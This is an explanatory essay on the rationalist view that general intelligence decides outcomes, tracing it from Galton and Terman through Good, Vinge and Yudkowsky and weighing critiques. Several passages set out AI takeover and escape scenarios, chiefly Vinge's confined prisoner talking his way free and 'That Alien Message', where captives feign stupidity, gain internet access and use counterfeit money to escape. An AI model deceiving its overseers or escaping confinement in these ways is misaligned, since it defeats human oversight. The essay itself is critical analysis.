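# How rationalist communities came to treat general intelligence as the main determinant of outcomes, and the critiques of that view

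## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The rationalist community is a network of writers and readers that formed from 2006 onward around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Many of its members hold that general intelligence, roughly the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situations, is the main determinant of who or what prevails. They have used this idea to explain why humans dominate other animals and why some people and countries do better than others. They have also used it to argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI could defeat humans who begin with nearly all the money, weapons and legal authority. Critics reply that resources, luck and social institutions affect outcomes more than this view implies.

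*Rat Traps* (2024), by Sheon Han, traces the community to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of human judgement that is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and a prominent contributor there, founded LessWrong as a spin-off in 2009. His essays from those years, the Sequences, set out the early arguments about intelligence. Others, including the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, soon started their own blogs. In the 2024 Astral Codex Ten survey, which Han treats as the nearest thing to a census, about 35% of respondents called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and only 20% libertarian, although outsiders tend to take the readers for libertarians.

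Rationalists' views on intelligence matter outside their own circle because they helped create AI safety, the field that tries to stop advanced AI from doing serious harm. A sceptical article, Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* (2026), describes rationalists and their allies as ubiquitous among both the people who develop AI and those who sound the alarm about it. The AI company DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, at a conference in Yudkowsky's circle, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka in *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* (2026). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about the danger of superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade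 Reaches Farther* (2026) that the book persuaded the US congressman Greg Casar, and that by the autumn of 2026 lawmakers were dropping in on Soares's meetings to ask how much time was left. If intelligence determines who wins a conflict, people will lose control of any system much more intelligent than they are, unless its aims happen to suit them. They have more time and more ways to resist if other factors matter as much.

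### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Psychologists use "intelligence" for something they can measure in people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on all the others, however different the tests look. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found the same pattern in every one. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that a general component, called g, accounts for around 40% of the differences in performance in Carroll's data, sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower strengths such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, measurement error, and good or bad days. Researchers find g reliably but still do not know what causes it. Godfrey Thomson worked out how the pattern could arise without any single underlying ability.

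IQ is a test score used to estimate g. Testers scale it so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically fall from the average, is 15. An IQ of 130 therefore places a person relative to other people, but the scale doesn't measure how far people are above chimpanzees or how far a machine might be above people.

That limitation bothered two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who sought a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that would fit humans, dogs and computer programs. They found that definitions proposed by psychologists commonly described an individual who acts in some environment, has some goal, and must cope with situations that nobody could have fully anticipated. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To measure this, they score the agent's expected success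 in each of a vast set of possible environments, give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, and add up the results. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the extra weight for simple ones. The verbal definition has been better received, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats it as one of the main candidates.

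Legg and Hutter define intelligence by its effects rather than by a list of component abilities. Reasoning and planning count because they help an agent reach its goals, and a capacity that no human has would count if it did the same. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word in much the same way. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they mean what separates humans from mice, rather than what separates nerds from jocks. They include charisma because it, too, comes from the brain.

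Using "intelligence" in two senses causes much confusion. A politician with an average IQ might keep winning elections through charm. That career is evidence that something other than intelligence brings success if the word means g, but evidence that intelligence brings success if it means everything the brain does to get results. Critics add that the broader definition nearly makes "intelligence" another word for power.

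### A little statistics

Most of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. If it is 0, knowing one doesn't help predict the other with a straight line.

In a hypothetical town, incomes average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and IQ and income correlate at 0.3. Someone with an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average, so the best guess for their income is 0.3 standard deviations above average, or $56,000. That guess is imprecise because incomes among townspeople with that IQ still have a standard deviation of about $19,000, barely less than in the town as a whole. If both measures follow a bell curve, roughly 62% of these people earn more than the town's average and 38% earn less.

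Variance explained is the square of the correlation, here 0.09, or 9%. Variance is the standard deviation squared, and knowing everyone's IQ reduces it by 9%. IQ can "explain" variance in this sense without causing it. For example, rich parents in this town might raise both their children's scores and their children's incomes, with the scores themselves having no effect on income.

Nine per cent of the variance sounds like very little, and people who want to belittle a finding often quote it in this form. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, think this habit is misleading. In an example they borrow, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much. It is worth only twice as much, which the unsquared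 correlations of 0.89 and 0.45 reflect. For comparison, height and weight correlate at 0.44 among American adults, so height explains about 19% of the variance in weight.

Comparing group averages can just as easily exaggerate the importance of IQ. In the imaginary town, people with an IQ of 130 earn $62,000 on average and people with an IQ of 70 earn $38,000. A chart of those averages would show income rising steadily with IQ, but would hide nearly all the variation among people with the same IQ. In real health research, Deary and colleagues report that a 15-point IQ advantage in youth goes with a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. The correlation between childhood scores and mortality is only about 0.15 to 0.2, which is 2 to 4% of the variance. Both descriptions are accurate, and writers tend to choose the one that suits their argument.

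### Four claims under one name

People who say that intelligence determines outcomes may mean any of four things.

- The species claim is that intelligence explains why humans dominate other animals. Over thirty years, Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from the same online supplement, humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none.
- The personal claim is that differences in intelligence explain most of the differences in people's success. A person who wants to move very fast could practise sprinting, but a LessWrong post called *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests working for a hedge fund and buying a sports car.
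- The group claim is that the average intelligence of a group or nation explains its wealth and power. The economist Garett Jones, in *Hive Mind* (2015), observes that nations in the bottom tenth for test scores are about one-eighth as rich and productive as nations in the top tenth.
- The machine claim is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would prevail over humans who start with far more resources. Such a system might begin with no property at all, invent a technology that nobody else has, and use it to take over the surface of the planet.

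None of these claims entails another. If every human had exactly the same g, test scores would not predict income, because a correlation requires variation. Humans would still have walked on the moon, and a machine far above the human level might outwit all of them. So a weak link between IQ and earnings does not refute the claim about machines. If a country's law set every salary by test score, the correlation would be perfect, but it would not show whether an AI with no legal right to own anything could defeat that country's army.

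Some writers accept only some of these claims. Jones defends the group claim but tells readers that their own IQ is not a good guide to what they will earn. He argues that people benefit from the skills of those around them, because high-scoring populations save more, cooperate more and choose better policies. He relies on a comparison of countries by Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who suspected that their own figures overstated how much the scores cause growth. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* accepts the species claim and considers the machine claim probable, but doubts that intelligence is the main source of power among individuals.

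The four claims are logically independent, but evidence for one would still bear on the others if a single quantity underlay them all. Whether one does is a large part of the current dispute. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that data support the extrapolation. Researchers have found something like g in rats and in primates, and a general factor in comparisons between species. He adds that, according to work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, one factor accounts for about 80% of the variance in AI models' benchmark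 scores on subjects from grammar to software engineering.

Yudkowsky and Soares need only a weaker claim. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, also from the supplement, they concede that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no fact about which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, the comparison is no longer hard. That seems right, and Alexander's evidence makes it hard to argue that calling a machine "smarter than a human" is meaningless. But it is evidence that abilities rise together, which is a separate matter from how much control over the world greater ability brings. Benchmarks cannot settle that second question because they don't test a system against opponents with armies.

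### What else might decide outcomes

Three other explanations of outcomes compete with intelligence: resource imbalance, luck and structure. Resource imbalance means that the side with more soldiers, money or computer chips tends to win, and a clever opponent may never get the chance to make up the difference. Structure means the arrangements that people are born into or depend on, such as class, institutions, personal connections and law.

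*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a post from inside the community, explains how structure gives people power. A rich man is powerful because banks and companies respond to his signature, his passwords and his identity papers. The post calls this "keyholder" power. Intelligence lets someone without the key find another way in, as a hacker does. That happens, but the post doubts that any individual has made a really drastic leap this way since humans began to allocate resources by privilege. It holds that in most situations the best predictor of how fast someone's power grows is how much they already have. It also notes that the most powerful politicians are plainly not the smartest people alive.

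Few rationalists claim that intelligence is all that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that success takes more than intelligence, since charismatic politicians and pop stars do very well and nerds don't run the world. They reply that they do not dispute this. Psychologists who study test scores don't make the sweeping claim either. Deary and colleagues regard general intelligence (g) as important but warn that it is "far from being all that matters".

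The dispute is over how much intelligence matters compared with resources, luck and social structure, and whether it matters more as the gap in intelligence widens. Someone can agree that the most intelligent person in a country hardly ever runs it and still expect a superintelligence to end up in charge. Humans differ from one another in intelligence much less than they differ from mice, so what holds within the human range may or may not hold outside it.

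## Where did the idea come from before there was a rationalist community?

The idea came from two largely separate sources. From the 1860s, scientists tried to measure how much ability people are born with and to show that it determines what they achieve. From about 1950, mathematicians and science fiction writers asked what would happen once a machine could think better than the people who built it. In the 1990s, both interests appeared on one internet mailing list and in the writing of a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

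### Measuring people

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), the Victorian scientist Francis Galton set out to show that people inherit their natural abilities. He had no mental tests, so he used fame as his measure. He picked out eminent judges, statesmen, writers and scientists and counted the eminent men among their relatives. Close relatives of eminent men were eminent far more often than other people, and the advantage shrank as the kinship grew more distant. Galton attributed this to heredity. But a judge's son also got money, schooling and introductions, and a judge's second cousin got less of all of them, so upbringing could explain much the same pattern.

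Galton started both the scientific study of differences in intelligence and the eugenics movement. He wanted to act on what he had concluded about inherited ability, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving a population through selective breeding. His books on inherited ability supplied the argument for it.

Charles Spearman measured ability by scores rather than fame. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he introduced g, which he took to be more than a statistical convenience. He had trouble saying what it was, but according to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought it tapped a kind of "mental energy". On this view, each person has some amount of a single general-purpose power and can apply it to any problem. Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between scores don't require such a power, but the idea is easy to extend from people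 to other kinds of mind.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, was the great promoter of intelligence testing in America. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* credits him with making "IQ" a household term and with coining "gifted" for bright children. In 1921 he began to follow about 1,500 high-scoring children, mostly Californians with IQs of 135 or more, and his successors continued the study for the rest of the subjects' lives. He hoped to disprove the stereotype that clever children were bookish misfits. But he also helped his subjects, which makes the study a less clean test of what a high IQ does by itself. When the father of fourteen-year-old Edward Dmytryk demanded his return, Terman wrote to the authorities on the boy's behalf because of his test score. Dmytryk grew up to direct Hollywood films.

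The children did well on the whole. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947), which followed them for twenty-five years, reported that most had been to college and many had entered the professions. Others had ordinary careers, and Terman and Oden concluded that intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated. They found that the most and least successful men in the group differed only slightly in IQ, and much more in family background, persistence and self-confidence. That comparison calls for caution, because everyone in the study had a very high score and IQ had little room to vary.

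William Shockley and Luis Alvarez both missed Terman's cutoff as boys and became more famous than anyone who passed it. Shockley shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956 and Alvarez won it in 1968, while, according to Nautilus, nobody in Terman's group ever won a Nobel. The story, a favourite of IQ's critics, is weak evidence against the test because future laureates are so rare that even a good test will probably miss some of them. Suppose that one child in a hundred passes a test, and that a future laureate has a one-in-three chance of passing. Future laureates are then about 33 times as likely to pass as children in general, yet the test will still miss both of any two future laureates about 44% of the time. The story does refute the idea that a childhood score below the cutoff rules out great scientific work.

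Terman, too, was a eugenicist. He belonged to the Human Betterment Foundation, a Californian organisation that promoted compulsory sterilisation. Shockley later campaigned for eugenics as well. Warne (2018), a psychologist who has reanalysed Terman's data, recalls an anonymous journal reviewer who questioned whether anyone should keep studying data "grounded in racist attitudes". Warne considers that view of Terman oversimplified. It seems possible to accept that eugenics shaped what Terman wanted from his results and still learn from his records of what became of the children.

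Terman's study inspired another, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University, which looked for talent by giving twelve-year-olds the SAT, an exam meant for students about to enter college. Charlton (1994) traces the study to 1968 and a Baltimore boy who had just finished seventh grade with startlingly high scores. The Johns Hopkins programmes went on to evaluate about half a million children from the top 3% in ability. Few of the prodigies became mathematicians, and many of the most able boys went into computer science, engineering and medicine. Other universities ran similar searches, and Yudkowsky took the test for Northwestern's, the Midwest Talent Search, when he was eleven.

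### The last invention

Alan Turing was already worrying about superior machines in 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which he imagined people keeping such machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, and thought that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, cites a gloomier text from the same year, in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip humans quickly and at some stage to take control.

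The fuller argument came from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts because its brain is too small. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. This argument placed a lizard, a baby and Newton on one scale, with the baby and Newton close together near the top. Rationalists later put much emphasis on that arrangement.

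Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its famous form. It has five steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
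5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

People often drop the condition at the end. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, stops just before it. Good was hopeful, and began his paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, which did not happen, and that it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was a very good guess for 1965.

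The writer James Barrat, in Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, calls this a simple and elegant proof. The first three steps do amount to a proof, since the definition more or less contains their conclusion. The fourth doesn't follow so easily. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later improvement is half the size of the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and so on, and none ever reaches 120. Every machine designs a better one, as Good predicted, but there is no explosion. Good also had to assume that improvements don't become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Economists and computer scientists have since tried to model when it would.

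Good's argument also concerns only design ability. He didn't explain how a machine that surpassed humans in thought would come to control anything. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, said more about that.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had used the word in a conversation years earlier, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential part, and said it could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from people working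 very closely with computers, or from biological improvements to the brain.

Vinge supported this mainly by comparing humans with other animals. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, in which variations are tested in the real world and the failures die. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would, he argued, differ from humans as humans differ from animals. Vinge quoted Good's argument but thought Good had missed its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

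Vinge didn't expect that confining a superhuman AI would help. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called this kind of mind, an ordinary one sped up, weak superhumanity. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even if it ran for a thousand years, so a mind of a better kind ought to be further beyond us than one that is only faster. He also thought governments couldn't ban the technology, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get it first.

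That is most of the claim rationalists would later make about machines. Vinge acknowledged how much of it rested on comparison, writing that he had "only analogies" to offer about what would happen a month or two after the Singularity. The prisoner story also depends on the masters listening to advice and acting on it.

Storytellers had the idea before the theorists did. In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), which Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* retells, engineers solder the last connection between all the giant computers in the universe. HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001*, appeared in 1968. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought harder than most about machine minds, notably in *Golem XIV*, but *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* points out that his main theoretical book on the subject was not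 available in full in English until 2014, so he probably had little effect on the people discussed here. According to Vinge, the idea also hurt science fiction writers first, because they could no longer set a believable human adventure in the far future. It's usually impossible to prove that a particular story changed anyone's mind, but Yudkowsky said that one had changed his.

### The Extropians

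The Extropians were a loose movement, based mainly in California, of people who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. Their mailing list, which started in 1991, brought together several people who later mattered to the rationalists, including Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In September 1998 they spent two weeks debating the Singularity with Vinge. The selected posts from that debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) open with the programmer Hal Finney asking whether humans could understand beings that had surpassed them. He called the comparison between humans and lower creatures "attractive", and nearly everyone in the discussion had to rely on it. Another commentator on Vinge's idea objected that any small group that raced ahead of everyone else would still suffer glitches and power failures, and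 would have to protect itself from an outraged majority.

Extropians also argued about IQ and race. In 1996, two years after *The Bell Curve* had made both subjects a public controversy in America, Bostrom sent the list an email defending blunt speech. He was then a postgraduate student, and later wrote *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to bring the claim about machine intelligence to academics. His example in the email was a demeaning claim about the average intelligence of Black people, and he used a racial slur. In January 2023 he published the email on his website with an apology, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it, and said he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care can produce differences in cognitive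 ability, and that he would leave the question of genetic causes to people with the relevant expertise. Many readers objected that he had apologised for the slur without clearly withdrawing the claim. Oxford University, his employer, investigated and told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

The email shows that Galton's subject, the inherited ability of different groups of people, came up on the same list where members were discussing superintelligence. A single email isn't enough to tell how common the views in it were among Extropians.

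### The young Yudkowsky

On 18 November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced two web pages to the Extropians. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, described "Staring Into The Singularity" as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and said its interim meaning of life was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The other page, "Algernon's Law", was a guide to making humans smarter, so the message combined the machine tradition with the testing tradition.

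The 2001 version of the first page, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opens with the rule of thumb that computers double in speed every two years, and with the question of what would happen to that pace once AIs took over the research. The calculation assumes that each doubling takes two years of work by minds at human speed. After the first doubling, the machines think twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole endless series adds up to four years. About a day and a half before the four years are up, the machines are a thousand times faster than at the start.

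The sum is right, but it assumes that only thinking time limits research. If every doubling also required six months to build a factory, and thinking could not shorten that time, the doublings would never come much faster than one every six months. Growth would still be very fast, but it would become infinite after four years only if nothing other than intelligence limited progress.

In the companion page, *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that evolution would already have adopted any simple change that made humans much smarter without drawbacks, so any such change must have them. He granted that intelligence had never been enough by itself, since being the tribe's best chess player was little help against a tiger. He also offered himself as an example of an unusual mind, citing first his SAT score of 1410 in the Midwest Talent Search. It was the second-highest combined score among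 some 8,000 seventh graders, and his report placed him in the 99.9998th percentile. In a 1999 revision he admitted that the percentile was worthless, because he had skipped a grade and was being compared with the wrong children. His own corrected estimate, to which he added "I don't know," ran from four to six standard deviations above the mean, which on a bell curve is anywhere from one person in 32,000 to one in a billion.

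Yudkowsky traced his belief that intelligence decides everything to his parents rather than to a score like that. He recalled that they kept telling him social skills and experience mattered more, especially when he found flaws in their religious arguments. In *The ways of child prodigies* (2005), he wrote that this only fixed in his mind "the sovereignty of intelligence". He later decided that he had drawn the wrong lesson. He thought he couldn't have been cleverer than two adults at that age, and that they had lost the argument because they reasoned badly, as intelligent people often do. That distinction between intelligence and rationality became the starting point of the community he founded.

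Vinge's influence is just as well documented. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) described borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading one sentence about the Singularity, and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. The evidence for a link to Galton and Terman is weaker. Yudkowsky took a test that descended from Terman's work and thought about himself in terms of its percentiles, but he doesn't name either man as a source in these writings. The testing tradition probably shaped his idea of intelligence, but it would be hard to show more than that.

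Yudkowsky also differed from the eugenicists over what to do about inequality in intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an essay from the Sequences, he calls intelligence the most unfair card people are dealt, more unfair than wealth, health or country of birth. As a teenager he concluded that everyone, himself included, needed more intelligence and that someone should find a way to provide it. At eleven he had planned to work on nanotechnology, but in 1996 he decided that it would be just one of the things a superintelligence invented.

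So in July 2000 he and a few supporters set up the Singularity Institute to bring about superintelligence. He was still confident that it would go well. He had long assumed that such an intelligent mind would also be good, since his own ethics seemed to him a product of his intelligence. In 1998 he had already admitted to the Extropians that ethical superintelligences might take humans apart for spare atoms, and that he would press on regardless. Later he decided that assuming intelligence would bring goodness had been his worst mistake, and that great intelligence could serve any goal. But he never changed his mind about how much intelligence could do. He now feared a mind with that much power and no guarantee of goodness, so he stopped trying to hasten superintelligence and began warning people about it.

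## How did the early rationalist writers argue for it?

Yudkowsky made the case in a few short essays in 2007 and 2008. Some are about what intelligence can do for a species or a machine, and others about brilliant people he had met or read. Later books kept the arguments about species and machines but left out nearly everything about people.

### From bare hands to the Moon

The best known of these essays is Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), published by his Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It begins five million years ago, when predators had claws, prey had shells and venom, and no species had ever won the arms race between them. The ancestors of humans, whom Yudkowsky calls the "Squishy Things", then appeared without armour or claws, and their bodies couldn't get nearly hot enough to melt metal. An observer who knew only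 how fast evolution works would have expected them to take at least ten million years to start flying across continents. Humans have since done so, set off nuclear explosions and left footprints on the Moon.

Written out as steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Early humans had no manufactured weapons, no machines and no money, and no bodily advantage that would explain what came later.
2. Humans now have all these things, and no other species has anything comparable.
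3. Humans did not find them in the forest. They made them.
4. Whatever enabled humans to make them is in the brain, and "intelligence" is the name for it.
5. So intelligence is the source of tools, weapons and money.
6. So a sufficiently intelligent AI could get such things too, even if it began with only an internet connection.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4, where Yudkowsky answers his critics. When people say that professional success takes more than intelligence, he replies that they talk as if charisma resided in the kidneys. When they say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that they talk as if guns had grown on trees. When they ask where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans did not find dollar bills fluttering down from the sky. In each case, he treats the critic's alternative to intelligence as a product of intelligence. If intelligence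 is defined this broadly, hardly any human success could count as evidence against his view.

The reply about charisma seems fair for machines, since one that could do everything a brain does could presumably learn to charm people. The reply about guns is much weaker. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun mean that a clever unarmed person will lose to a dull armed one, and the cleverness of gunsmiths doesn't help the unarmed person. Guns also took thousands of years of metalworking and chemistry by people who mostly never met. Yudkowsky credits all of that to "the human species" and then compares the species with a single AI. If the credit belongs to knowledge accumulated over generations rather than to individual brains, a question anthropologists have written a good deal about, step 6 needs a further argument.

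Money raises a similar problem. Yudkowsky writes that it exists only because people go on believing in it. An AI that used money would therefore depend on people willing to accept it.

His argument about imagination was stronger. He observed that it "just sounds wrong" to promise a trip to Mars, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cure for ageing from one source, although one source had already cured smallpox and built aeroplanes.

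### The village idiot and Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky describes a diagram he often drew in lectures. He first draws a line from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein", which is how the range of intelligence looks in everyday life. He then draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all crowded near its left end, the last two side by side. Good had arranged a lizard, a baby and Newton in the same way, but Yudkowsky leaves far more space beyond Einstein than Good left beyond Newton.

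Yudkowsky gives two reasons for placing Einstein close to the village idiot on the scale of intelligence. First, both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ at most by what he calls engine tweaks. Second, he argues that the human brain is badly suited to science. Evolution shaped it for chasing deer and arguing over who deserved more of the meat, and people have to concentrate hard to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 a month. Nobody comes close to that, so he concludes that there is plenty of room above Einstein.

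Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and left him speechless by saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to science fiction, which had introduced him at twelve to the idea of a Jupiter-sized computer. He admitted in the same essay that arguing from fiction is a fallacy, but thought fiction helped people imagine minds outside the human range.

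Hofstadter had a point, because the line has no units and so doesn't show how far apart any two points on it are. If it measures anatomy, Einstein and the idiot are close together, but the mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too and ought to be close to both of them. If it measures which problems a mind can solve, the gap between Einstein and the idiot may be very wide, since Einstein solved some that the idiot could not have solved in a thousand years. The diagram is still a good reminder that the human range needn't be the whole range.

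Many readers also inferred from it that an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would pass the top almost at once. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long this would take, partly out of "youthful idealism". He added that it had still taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The day before he published that essay, Yudkowsky published a story about what a better mind could do with very little evidence. *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second. Each star either brightens or dims, so each flicker carries one bit of information. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and scientists work out that the bits form something like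 a picture. They have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. By the third picture they can infer how the objects in it accelerate, and after that the new pictures surprise them little.

Much later, people realise that they are living in a simulation run by rather dim aliens, whose time passes far more slowly. They pretend to be stupid and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then use counterfeit money to pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post, and the contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. All this takes three alien days and half a billion human years. The story resembles Vinge's prisoner story, but the speed advantage is about sixty billion instead of a million, and it describes the steps between thinking and escaping.

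Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence, one that adjusts its confidence in every hypothesis just as the evidence warrants, could watch a falling apple through a webcam and be considering Einstein's theory of gravity, general relativity, by the third frame. It might still rank that theory below Newton's.

The mathematics behind this is sound. One bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits can therefore, at best, pick out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and a webcam picture contains millions of bits. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, which gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer could run and more weight to simpler ones. It would need infinite computing power, so no real machine can carry it out.

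Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration. If a camera takes a picture every tenth of a second, and the apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimetres in the three frames, then it fell 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second. That increase of 9.8 centimetres from one interval to the next corresponds to an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. But Newton's theory gives that figure, Einstein's gives it to within roughly one part in a billion, and so does a simple rule that things near the ground speed up at that rate.

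A computational physicist made this objection at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Three frames can't show that gravity weakens with distance, which Newton needed to know. A webcam also records only the brightness of light through three coloured filters, not a spectrum. The physicist argued that, without other knowledge, an infinite number of possible laws would fit the pictures. In the discussion that followed, defenders replied that Einstein's equations might look as simple as Newton's to a mind that knew the right mathematics well, and that both theories together would fit into less data than one picture holds. Another commenter answered that the machine would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, on a planet, at an apple, which would be harder than finding the laws because those facts take far more information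 to describe.

The physicist seems to be right about an AI that has seen three frames and nothing else. One of the more sympathetic commenters declined to defend Yudkowsky's claim about such an AI, and said that he sometimes made statements much stronger than his larger point needed. That larger point, that a better mind could learn more than people do from the same evidence, still holds. In the comments on *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, Yudkowsky also agreed with a critic that a program which had found physical laws in data was no evidence for his claim, and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

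The story has a different weakness as an argument about power, which is that its heroes have such favourable conditions. They have half a billion years, a whole civilisation of geniuses, and captors who never suspect them. They also need an alien laboratory to make the proteins and an alien to mix them. Yudkowsky shows that very fast thinkers might find such help, but their success in the story depends on his choice to make the aliens gullible.

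### The people he met

In September 2008 Yudkowsky turned from comparing species to comparing individuals. *The Level Above Mine* begins with the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose book on probability theory so impressed a friend of Yudkowsky's that he compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire. Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression, and the friend awkwardly said no. Yudkowsky also asked a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew anyone with substantially more native intelligence than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky considered that he might simply be "dumber than Conway" in every respect, and that some younger person might solve in passing the problems that had held him up for years. He refused to console himself with the thought that less brilliant people can still do important things in their chosen field, writing that he knew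 "that's not how it works."

The next essay, *Competent Elites*, looked at business people in the same way. Yudkowsky had expected venture capitalists to be fools in suits, and was shocked when one, Steve Jurvetson, refuted a bad analogy between immune systems and nanotechnology by correctly explaining how viruses evolve. He later went to a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives. He found them visibly much smarter than ordinary people, quicker to understand and readier to take suggestions, and also happier and "more alive". He said that hedge-fund traders sparkled, while partners in lesser venture capital firms could hold up their end of a conversation but did not sparkle. He put the few members of Congress he had met at about the same level as those partners.

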